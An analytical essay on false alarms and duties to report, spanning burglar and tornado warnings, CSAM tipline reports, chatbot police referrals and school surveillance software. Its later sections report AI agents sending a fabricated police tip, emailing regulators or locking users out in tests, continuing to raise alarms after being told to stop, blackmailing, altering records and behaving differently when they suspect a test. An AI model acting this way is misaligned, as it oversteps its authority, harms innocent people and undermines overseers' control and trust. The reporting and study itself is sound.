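Another experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, had student pilots perform a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As the alert gave more false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and did better on the flying task. Ignoring alarms benefits a busy person by saving time immediately, whereas a missed emergency may never come to light.

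### Air traffic controllers

The best field test of the cry-wolf effect involved working air traffic controllers, whose software sounds a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to examine 497 of these alerts at five facilities, counting a change in an aircraft's path as a response.

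The air traffic controllers' alerts were false 47 percent of the time. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that got too close to each other. But the comparison covered only five facilities, and the alert was a backup for controllers, who were already watching the aircraft and often acted before it sounded. The finding may not carry over to dispatchers who receive burglar alarms or crash calls, because they usually have no other source of information.

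Other counts of false alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were nuisances. The estimates relied partly on whether controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). That is about the same false alarm rate as burglar alarms have, and the five-facility study can't show whether controllers would stay as attentive at that rate.

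### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and people who ignore a real one can die. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm records, using data up to 2004. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. The study estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm share over the period had cut deaths by 4 to 11 percent. It also found that false alarms did about as much harm as longer warning times did good, so issuing warnings more freely would not save lives overall.

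In a later survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that neither the number of warnings in a county nor the share that were false predicted whether residents had taken protective action after a warning. They questioned 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of warnings in each person's county. On average, 87 to 88 percent of a county's warnings had been false. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because they paid more attention to warnings.

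One study counted deaths, which don't depend on anyone's memory, while the survey relied on what people said they had done. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can adjust for only some of those differences. A county's false-alarm share is also a crude measure when warnings are rare, since a county with two warnings in five years can only have a share of 0, 50 or 100 percent. An earlier national survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, also found that residents misjudged their county's record, but there the actual record predicted whether they took protective action. On balance, the evidence suggests a modest effect that is hard to detect in surveys.

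### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the stakes differ. A student who ignores a true alarm loses two points, while a family that ignores a true tornado warning may lose its house or a family member. Sheltering for half an hour is a minor inconvenience by comparison, even if most warnings are false.

The feedback people get on alarms also differs. Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice trials, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then showed them a table of how often the alarm was right. Few residents keep a tally of tornado warnings. Police are closer to the students, because officers who respond to a burglar alarm usually find out within minutes that nothing is there. That may be why police departments gave burglar alarms a low priority while people in the Southeast went on trusting tornado warnings.

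The reason for a false alarm may also affect trust. A tornado warning counts as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area, or if nobody can confirm that there was one. A resident who saw the sky turn black may not consider that warning a mistake. Controllers can usually see on the radar why a conflict alert sounded, since the aircraft were approaching each other. Officers who respond to a burglar alarm at an empty shop have no such explanation. Breznitz tested whether explaining the causes of false alarms could restore a warning's credibility.

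Mackie points out that Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf has a second version, in which the boy isn't lying. He really sees a wolf, but each time the villagers' noise scares it off, so they find nothing and stop believing him. Police are in the same position when an alarm scares off a burglar before they arrive.

Warnings from one source can also wear down trust in another. Mackie surveyed people in fire-prone parts of Australia during the 2011–12 bushfire season, and the results suggested that media stories over the winter had tired them of the subject before the official warnings began. If the same is true of automated monitors, unreliable ones could damage the credibility of a reliable competitor, and fining the unreliable ones would help the rest.

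### Alarms that give the odds

Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, show how likely an event is, while ordinary alarms are only on or off. The alarm industry's AVS-01 scale applies a similar idea to burglar alarms.

In theory, grading alarms by strength should help a lot. Suppose again that 30 of 100 alarms are real, and that the monitor labels 25 of them strong and 75 weak, with 20 real alarms in the strong group and 10 in the weak group. Someone who answers only the strong alarms makes 85 correct decisions (20 answered and 65 ignored), compared with 70 for someone who ignores every alarm. This gain requires no improvement in the sensor, because it comes from reporting information about each signal that an ungraded alarm discards.

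Experiments only partly support grading alarms. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms have significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. But in a dissertation on alerts about conflicts between aircraft, Colcombe found that three-stage alerts did not make up for the harm done by a monitor that sounded too readily. People using it still did worse at their other tasks. Even a weak alarm interrupts, and auditory alerts in particular pulled attention away from other work.

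Grading alarms should therefore be most useful to a dispatcher who cannot check an alarm and has other calls waiting. It is also better for weak alarms to wait silently on a screen than for each one to ring a phone.

### Who pays in the experiments

Most of the laboratory participants were students, and the field studies covered controllers and residents, so applying the results to police officers and dispatchers takes some guesswork. In all of these studies, the person who answered a false alarm lost points, time or attention. A police officer earns the same salary whether or not an alarm is false, and the department usually decides which calls to answer.

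Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to answer every alarm when people cannot check alarms, most alarms are false, and a missed event would be disastrous. Airline pilots already have such orders for collision warnings, and Chicago's rule for gunshot alerts worked in much the same way. Verified response is also a binding rule, but one under which officers do not answer unverified alarms. Either rule prevents officers from answering some alarms and ignoring others at random, as Bliss's students did.

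None of these experiments varied who paid for a false alarm. A simple experiment could have one participant send alarms and another answer them, charging the sender for false alarms in some rounds and the responder in others. If people follow the odds that an alarm is real as closely as Bliss's students did, charging the sender would raise the response rate only if it raised the share of alarms that were real. Brookhaven's fines on alarm companies did not clearly raise that share, so officers there had little reason to take the remaining alarms more seriously. But responders might also be more willing to answer if they felt compensated for wasted trips, and the experiment could separate that effect from the effect of better odds.

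A study would also need to count the real events that senders did not warn people about. Texas officials had once ordered evacuations that proved unnecessary. Mackie reports that when Hurricane Alicia approached in 1983, they decided not to recommend one because they feared that people would accuse them of "being wrong again". The storm killed 21 people, though it is unclear whether an evacuation would have saved any of them.

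## Tips generated by software under a duty to report

Alarm fines punish a sender for a mistaken alert, whereas a legal duty to report usually punishes only silence.

American law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. Their reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established, has run since 1998. NCMEC sorts the reports and makes them available to police. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, only about 170,000 of them from members of the public, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

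Software finds much of the material. A program gives each file a marker called a hash and compares it with the hashes of images people have already identified as abuse. By the end of 2025 NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts look at an image at least three times before adding it to the list.

### What the law punishes

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised the maximum fines for failing to do so. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure, up from $150,000, and up to $1 million for a later one, up from $300,000. The fines apply only if the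 company knowingly and wilfully failed to report.

A mistaken report costs the company almost nothing. The law bars lawsuits and criminal charges that arise from reporting, with exceptions for intentional misconduct, malice and a few similar cases. The company also has "sole discretion" over what a report contains, so a report that names no user or place still satisfies the duty.

The law does not require online companies to scan, and it punishes them only for knowingly failing to report. They can therefore avoid a fine by not scanning, unlike the bank in Takáts's model, which could be fined even if it did not look. A higher fine can give companies that scan a reason to report every match, and other companies a reason not to start scanning.

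When European Union law first barred voluntary scanning, in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58 percent until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026. A charge for false reports could also reduce reporting if it made scanning too expensive.

The REPORT Act also extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child over the internet with the intent to commit a sexual offence. Enticement reports rose by 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million, and trafficking reports rose by 323 percent. NCMEC attributes the growth partly to the Act and says the trafficking figures are becoming more realistic. But NCMEC also found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports in these two categories, and police could not pursue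 many of them. This is roughly what Takáts predicts when the penalty for not reporting grows, although counting prosecutions would test the prediction better than counting complaints.

### How many reports police can use

NCMEC was having a hard time following up on reports to its tipline before the recent growth in AI-related reports. In 2024 Stanford's Internet Observatory, a research group, said the tipline needed better technology, according to The Verge's *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle*.

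NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, usually the user's details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little information, or if companies have already reported the image many times. For 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Those add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so neither figure gives a reliable share of all reports. NCMEC's figures also do not show how many referrals police used.

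More than 10 percent of company reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to locate the offence. NCMEC can't send those reports to a local police force, though federal agencies can see them.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* describes NCMEC's complaints about eight companies, which together sent 81 percent of the 2025 reports.

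| Company | Reports in 2025 | Among NCMEC's complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Weak reports on enticement and trafficking; duplicates |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child abuse |
| Amazon AI Services | over 1.1 million | No usable report among them |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Police called over 80% of those they gave feedback on unusable |
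| Discord | nearly 490,000 | No location or account details for people in reported chats |
| X.AI | over 135,000 | Over 90% unusable at first, for lack of user details |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Location given in 4%, down from 35% in 2024 |
| Roblox | over 65,000 | Child victims not identified in chat reports |

Snapchat's figure is the only one based on police feedback. It may be too pessimistic, because officers who receive a useless report have more reason to reply than officers who are busy with a good one.

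TikTok's tips about unrelated content are false alarms in the ordinary sense. Grindr's tips without locations may concern real abuse, but police don't know where to go to check. Better detection software would help reduce the unrelated tips but wouldn't supply the missing locations.

### Amazon's million matches

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before training AI models on it. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible matches. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. It retracted the other 1,093,671. The false-alarm rate was 99.6 percent, slightly higher than that of burglar alarms.

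Much of the false alarm problem comes from how rare real abuse material was among the files Amazon scanned. Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If the number was two billion, its software wrongly flagged only about one innocent file in 1,800, but only about two files in a million were real abuse material, so false alarms far outnumbered real finds. Amazon had also set the software to flag doubtful matches. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, quotes a spokesperson who described an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced many false positives.

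Nobody who received the reports could tell that they were false, because they contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC told the company that the reports were useless to police. It learned about the false matches only in January 2026, after a year of reports.

The errors misled the public too. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to a box marked "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Companies ticked it for AI-made images, for prompts that asked for such images, and for old photographs found in training data. Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, accounting for 78 percent of all reports with that mark, but none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image. The New York Times interpreted the total as a surge in AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the newspaper.

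NCMEC's published total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 still includes Amazon's 1.1 million. Without them, the total would be about 400,000.

If a reviewer needed 10 seconds per file and cost $50 an hour, reviewing all 1,098,047 files before reporting them would have taken about 3,050 hours and cost about $150,000. That is less than a fifth of the maximum fine for a single failure to report. Amazon reviewed the files only after Bloomberg and a Senate committee had asked about the reports.

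Amazon already pays part of the tipline's costs. It gives NCMEC money and computing credits, holds a seat on its board, and in 2025 helped fund improvements to the system that sorts reports. But these contributions are gifts, and their size doesn't depend on how many of Amazon's reports are false.

### A file that nobody at the company has opened

Some American courts require police to get a warrant before opening a reported file that no one at the company has viewed. When an employee has already viewed the file, an officer who opens it sees only what a private person has already seen, but when only software has flagged it, the officer is the first person to look, which is much closer to a search. A report filed by software alone can therefore carry less legal weight than one a person checked.

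This arguably undervalues software. A hash is on NCMEC's list because people looked at the original image several times, so an exact match should be more reliable than one tired reviewer. The best counterargument is Amazon's reports, which also came from matches against a database of known images. Of every 250 reports, 249 were wrong because the company had set its matching threshold too loosely, and an officer reading one would not know the threshold.

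The warrant rule moves work from the company to the police. If applying for a warrant takes an officer three hours at $50 an hour, it costs the public $150. A 10-second look by a company reviewer would have cost about 14 cents. By Calabresi's test, the company should do the review, but the law gives it little reason to.

The law may even give companies a reason not to have people review flagged images. A reviewer who confirms an image gives the company the "actual knowledge" that triggers the duty to report and the fine for failing to, while it is less clear that a software match does. The law also requires companies to minimize the number of employees who can see reported images. Some companies may also want to spare their staff the images, although in Amazon's case nearly everything the reviewers saw would have been harmless.

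### What public pressure changed

NCMEC can label reports and complain, but it cannot deal with bad ones the way Spokane police dealt with unpaid alarm fines. By law, it must make each report available to at least one law enforcement agency, no matter who sent it or how little it contains.

NCMEC's private complaints had mixed results. When it raised the unrelated content with TikTok, the company said it was working on other priorities and could not give a date for a fix. X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information, but only after NCMEC bypassed X.AI's staff and took the matter to its sister company, X Corp.

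In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's complaints and demanded answers. By August all eight companies had made changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the web address and the file. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more.

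This account comes from the senator's office and an organisation that needs the companies' cooperation, and it doesn't include the share of reports that police can now use. But Grindr must have had the locations all along, because it resubmitted thousands of reports with them. The information was missing mostly because the sender chose to leave it out, and a few months of bad publicity changed that without a fine or legislation.

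That probably works only because there are so few senders. Five companies filed more than three-quarters of the 2025 reports, and a senator can write to eight companies. It wouldn't work for a city that had to shame 10,000 alarm owners one by one.

Pressure to send fewer bad reports can also suppress good ones. Roblox told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was updating its reporting threshold to cut unusable reports, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. NCMEC had also complained that Roblox reported too few cases of groups that push children into harming themselves, compared with what the public reported about the platform. A higher threshold could make this underreporting worse.

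### When a chatbot user seems dangerous

The CyberTipline law covers sexual crimes against children. If a user tells a chatbot about plans to shoot someone, that law leaves the AI company to decide whether to call the police.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026), but it promised a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). Until OpenAI publishes outcomes, the public can't tell how many of the referrals prevented attacks and how many led to wasted visits.

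The same company filed about 75,000 AI-related reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, more than 180 for each police referral over a comparable period. The two kinds of report differ in many ways, including how often users do the things reported and how easily software can recognise them. But companies can be fined for failing to make CyberTipline reports and have immunity for mistaken ones, and a law that extended those terms to threats of violence would probably greatly increase the number of police referrals.

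Whether that would be good depends on how many of the flagged users are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack in a given quarter. The software flags 90 of them, but it also flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 10,000 people who were writing thrillers, venting or joking. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged users are planning an attack.

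Suppose that staff read the flagged conversations and pass 200 to police, 60 of which involve real threats. Police would find a real threat in 30 percent of referrals and have good reason to take the next one seriously, but 40 of the 100 attackers would go unreported. If staff passed on every flagged conversation, only 10 attackers would go unreported, but police would have 10,000 harmless people to visit.

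The argument for a lower threshold is that attacks do so much harm. If a visit costs $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of stopping an attack that would do $10 million of harm, it is worth making whenever the chance of a real threat is above 0.1 percent. On that basis police should want all 10,090 names.

One argument against a duty to report is the harm it could do to innocent users. If an unjustified visit does $20,000 of harm through fear, lost work or neighbours' suspicion, the threshold rises to about 2 percent and the full list is no longer worth sending. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expected a police visit. Some of them would then miss out on help, and the software would have less to detect. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give harm to innocent users, which better detection data would not settle.

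OpenAI is also using measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT is giving more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs, and OpenAI plans to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. A user flagged by mistake then loses a conversation. But someone who is planning an attack can close the window, and nobody else will know.

### Who bears the cost

False alarms take up the time of police and NCMEC staff. NCMEC said that unrelated content from TikTok and Discord caused "major workflow issues" for its staff and for officers. Only about one report in 400 in 2025, some 53,000, was urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, and a person or program has to find those among the rest. NCMEC counts 11 times when Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

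Sending many reports can make a company look diligent. NCMEC told Grassley that companies boast of how many reports they submit and don't mention that millions of them lack basic information. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the jury heard in February 2026 that Meta had sent an overwhelming number of tips while groomers could still reach children on its platform.

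Children whose cases sit in the queue are harmed the most, and nobody has measured how much longer bad reports make them wait. Evidence can also be lost during the delay, because companies have to keep the contents of a report for only a year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act.

The number of reports may rise, since OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool in November 2026. It also offered support for investigators, so OpenAI, at least, is paying for some help for the people who receive reports.

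Amazon's million false reports named no users, so they accused nobody. False reports from social media can be much more harmful. NCMEC complained that Meta had not dealt with false positives from software that guesses whether users are lying about their age. If such software mistakes an adult for a child, an ordinary conversation between two adults could be reported to police as an attempt to exploit a minor. The law limits whom police may tell about a report, which gives the accused some protection. But people who are wrongly reported cannot sue the company unless it acted with malice or something close to it.

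## AI systems that raise alarms themselves: incidents and model tests

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a tip that was not based on any match, sensor or witness, whereas even Amazon's million bad reports began with a software match to a file.

### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form.

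At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in and submitted the form. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The message also gave the street named on the page and asked police to make contact. But the model left the name and contact fields blank, and the page contained no description to match, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

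Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, so the model had to judge whether submitting an invented murder tip was destructive. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but that this view might change.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside cases in which its models had got around paywalls or run commands on other people's servers. It said all of these had "minimal real-world impact". In most of them the model worked around an obstacle, but in Philadelphia it faced none.

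Anthropic found the tip in its own records on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

### What the tip cost, and what the spam filter did

After Anthropic's call, police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No detective spent time on it, so the direct cost of the false alarm was close to zero.

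Police staff later searched the records, checked whether anyone had broken into the site and prepared a public statement. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that senior officers also met Anthropic's representatives. Philadelphia's taxpayers paid for that time. Anthropic paid for its own investigation and for new safeguards, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Police have not said which killing the tip was about, so any family with a case on the site may wonder whether the tip was about theirs.

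The model's tip accused nobody, perhaps only because the page contained no name to use. A false tip from a person can do much more damage. In 2014 a caller accused two men of shooting a young woman in Philadelphia during a robbery. Police brought both men in for questioning, decided they had nothing to do with it, and charged the caller with making a false report (Associated Press, 2014).

The spam filter worked well here, but officials haven't explained why it caught the tip. If it reacted to the missing name and vague wording, it would probably also catch a tip from a frightened witness who wanted to stay anonymous. If it reacted to signs that a program was filling in the form, it would catch every AI agent's tip, including true ones.

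Suppose a tip site receives 1,000 submissions a month, of which 20 are genuine (these numbers are invented). A filter that catches 95 percent of the junk and 5 percent of the genuine tips would spare detectives 931 useless messages and hide one genuine tip. Someone could skim the whole spam folder in about eight hours a month, at 30 seconds a message, which is probably worth doing for an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that neither the police nor Anthropic knew the tip existed until September, so it seems nobody was skimming the folder closely enough to notice it.

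### Cameras that look for guns

Some schools buy software that scans video from ordinary security cameras for anything shaped like a gun. The software sends suspicious images to a person, who decides whether to alert the school or police. These schools want a fast response to every credible image, whereas a spam filter protects police from bad reports by filtering them out.

On 20 October 2025 a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, and had been eating a bag of crisps. About 20 minutes later several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, and showed him the picture that had prompted the police response.

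People checked that picture at least twice before officers arrived:

1. The software, made by a company called Omnilert, flagged the image.
2. Omnilert's reviewers thought it looked like a gun and passed it to the school district's safety team.
3. The safety team saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal, who didn't realise that the team had cancelled it, reported the alert to the school's police officer.
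5. That officer called the local precinct for support.

The second check caught the false alarm that the first had missed, but the cancellation didn't reach the person about to act. When a monitoring company cancels a burglar alarm, it tells the 911 centre, which can recall the patrol car. In Baltimore County, the alert and the cancellation went to several people at the school and the district, any of whom could still call police.

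Omnilert expressed regret and called the alert a false positive, but said the process had "functioned as intended" because people had checked the image quickly. The district's superintendent also said the software had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. Neither explanation helps the student, who bore most of the harm from the mistake.

Two months later a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a similar system, from the company ZeroEyes, flagged a student with a clarinet. The student was wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day and holding the instrument like a rifle. A ZeroEyes employee had reviewed the image and sent the alert. A co-founder of the company denied that this was an error and said it was better to send help than not.

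That view is reasonable from the company's side. A missed gun could lead to children's deaths and the end of the business, while a lockdown over a clarinet embarrasses it somewhat. The school loses a morning, and students spend part of it hiding when there is no shooter. Few parents would object to one such morning if the system stopped a massacre, so whether the false alarms are justified depends on how often they happen and how often the system stops an attack.

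In January 2025, Omnilert's software missed a gun at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria. The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras for the software to detect his gun. The software later reacted to the guns of responding officers.

Real guns appear on school cameras so rarely that most alarms from even excellent software will be false. Suppose a district runs 1,000 cameras for ten hours a day, and the software wrongly detects a gun once in every 3.6 million seconds of video. That is ten false detections a day. If reviewers dismiss 99 percent of them, 18 still reach the schools over a 180-day year. If a real gun appears once in three years and the system always catches it, the schools get 54 false alerts for each real one.

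The company's own reviewers do most of the checking in that example, so the buyer pays for it through the subscription. As with gunshot sensors, a wrong alert normally costs the company nothing extra.

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells walk-through weapon scanners, of exaggerating how well they could tell weapons from harmless belongings. The settlement required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. The risk of losing contracts gives sellers a reason to be honest about their error rates. But because the case was about advertising, a company that admits to a high rate of false alarms would not owe a refund.

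### Software that reads pupils' messages

Some American schools also pay for software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence, bullying or suicide. At Gaggle, one of the best-known suppliers, staff review messages flagged by the software, and the school then gets an alert. In an emergency the school may call the police.

Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months, according to figures the Associated Press obtained from the district and published in 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of those alerts came from homework.

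More than a third of the alerts deserved attention, which is far better than the 1 to 6 percent for burglar alarms. One reason is that teenage unhappiness is more common than burglary. Another is that "deserved attention" is an easier test to pass than "a crime took place". The same reporting found that one Florida district, Polk County, had received nearly 500 alerts in four years, and that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's mental health law, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger and others may have been sent to a psychiatric ward over a bad joke, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

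In 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people in an online chat with classmates who had been teasing her. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive later said the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment.

The software correctly detected the words she had typed, but there was no threat. An officer who answers a burglar alarm can see that the shop is empty, whereas a message looks just as bad after an officer arrives. More therefore depends on the people who read the alert first. A counsellor who knows the girl can settle the question in a short conversation, which takes little of the school's time and is far easier on her than a police response.

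### Models that report people they work for

Customers buy gun-detection cameras and school monitoring software to send alerts. Researchers have also tested whether AI agents contact the authorities without being asked.

The question became prominent in May 2025 with Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers tested Opus 4 by giving it a simulated workplace, tools such as email or a command line, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. Some of the instructions told it to take initiative. Under those conditions it often acted drastically, locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found that a drug company had faked clinical trial data and wrote to federal regulators. Anthropic said earlier models had done this too, but less readily.

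Others soon reproduced the result. Theo Browne, a software developer, released SnitchBench, a test that gave models internal documents from an invented healthcare company and counted how often they emailed the government or the press. Models from several companies did. O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* notes these replications, but its writer believed that nobody had seen the behaviour outside tests.

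How often a model reports misconduct depends so much on the set-up that a single rate means little. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged various kinds of misconduct and changed one thing at a time. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions nudged the model to act morally. They fell when the model had a more complicated task, and also when it had more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave it something else to do.

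An ordinary office agent usually has a long task, a set procedure and no instructions about morality, so the early tests probably overstate how often a model working in a real company's accounts department would email the police.

#### Sugar in the sweets

Nearly all of these tests show the model a real offence, so they measure how often it reports one but not how often it would report an innocent person. The rate of false reports matters more to the people who receive the reports.

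The best evidence on false alarms raised by AI models comes from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. One AI system plays the user and simulates the tools, and another scores what the tested model does. Anthropic tested 14 models with it. Some of them tried to report organisations for acts that were deliberately harmless in the test scenarios, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. The models seem to have responded to story details such as secret memos and worried employees, and given too little weight to whether anyone was being harmed.

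Suppose one office task in 100,000 exposes a crime that police would want to know about, and a model reports every such task. If it also reports one innocent task in 1,000, about 1 percent of its reports are right, which is no better than the rate for burglar alarms. For half its reports to be right, it must report no more than about one innocent task in 100,000.

Showing that a model very rarely makes false reports takes many test scenarios. If it makes none in 300 harmless scenarios, the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that its false report rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 at the same confidence level takes about 300,000 harmless scenarios with no false reports.

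#### Newer models

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a statement of the values it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting people to outsiders without authorisation. Claude can still object, refuse to continue or raise the matter with the people it works for.

Later tests have not shown that the problem has gone away. In July The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulated scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude warned the company's leaders. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and told it to stop, but Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. The lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. The researchers built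 the scenario to provoke a conflict, so it is better evidence of what Claude can do than of what it is likely to do.

Anthropic has reported substantial progress on a related problem, models blackmailing people in its earlier tests. The same research described agents that altered records or hid code changes to pursue their own aims. Reports from an agent that alters records are hard to trust, because the agent could have fabricated the evidence attached to them.

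Newer models are also better at noticing tests. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that, in 43 percent of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure was 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about which way this pushed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may hold back a report because it thinks the examiners disapprove, or send one because it thinks no real person will suffer.

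#### Should they be able to report?

The case for letting an AI agent report wrongdoing is that it may be the only witness. If a company replaces its bookkeepers with software, it also removes the people who might have noticed a fraud and told a regulator. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since its constitution says that a ban on such reporting departs from what an exemplary professional would do.

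It nevertheless gives three reasons for the ban: Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. The third is probably the easiest to fix. A regulator could open a channel for AI systems that accepts structured evidence and doesn't send anyone to a person's home because of a single message.

Deception is a harder problem. An agent usually sees only the files it receives, and someone who wants to hurt a competitor could plant forged documents where the competitor's agent will read them. A human accountant can check suspicious documents by phoning a colleague or walking to the warehouse. If the agent reports them without checking, the forger could use it to send the police to the competitor.

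Burglar alarm companies check doubtful signals by phoning the owner first, and an AI agent could similarly raise its concern with the user. That works for most innocent explanations, but if the user is committing the crime, it warns them. Compliance departments partly solve this problem in large companies, because an agent could report its concern to someone other than the suspect. A small firm run by one person has nobody else for the agent to ask.

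### When the receivers changed the price

Police have little control over what arrives on a tip line, but software maintainers can do more to limit bad reports, and one project has tried several ways to discourage people from sending them.

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and billions of devices use it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws. By early 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each.

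Unlike an alarm fine, a bug bounty pays for true reports and charges nothing for false ones. That worked while writing a convincing report took skill and time. Then chatbots could write one in minutes, with plausible function names and an imaginary flaw, and people could with almost no effort send reports that had a tiny chance of being right. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that more than 15 percent of reports used to be genuine, but fewer than 5 percent were in 2025.

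Three or four members of a small, mostly volunteer security team spent between half an hour and three hours on each report. If a typical report took three hours of work in total, the team spent about 20 hours for each genuine flaw when 15 percent of reports were valid, and 60 hours when 5 percent were.

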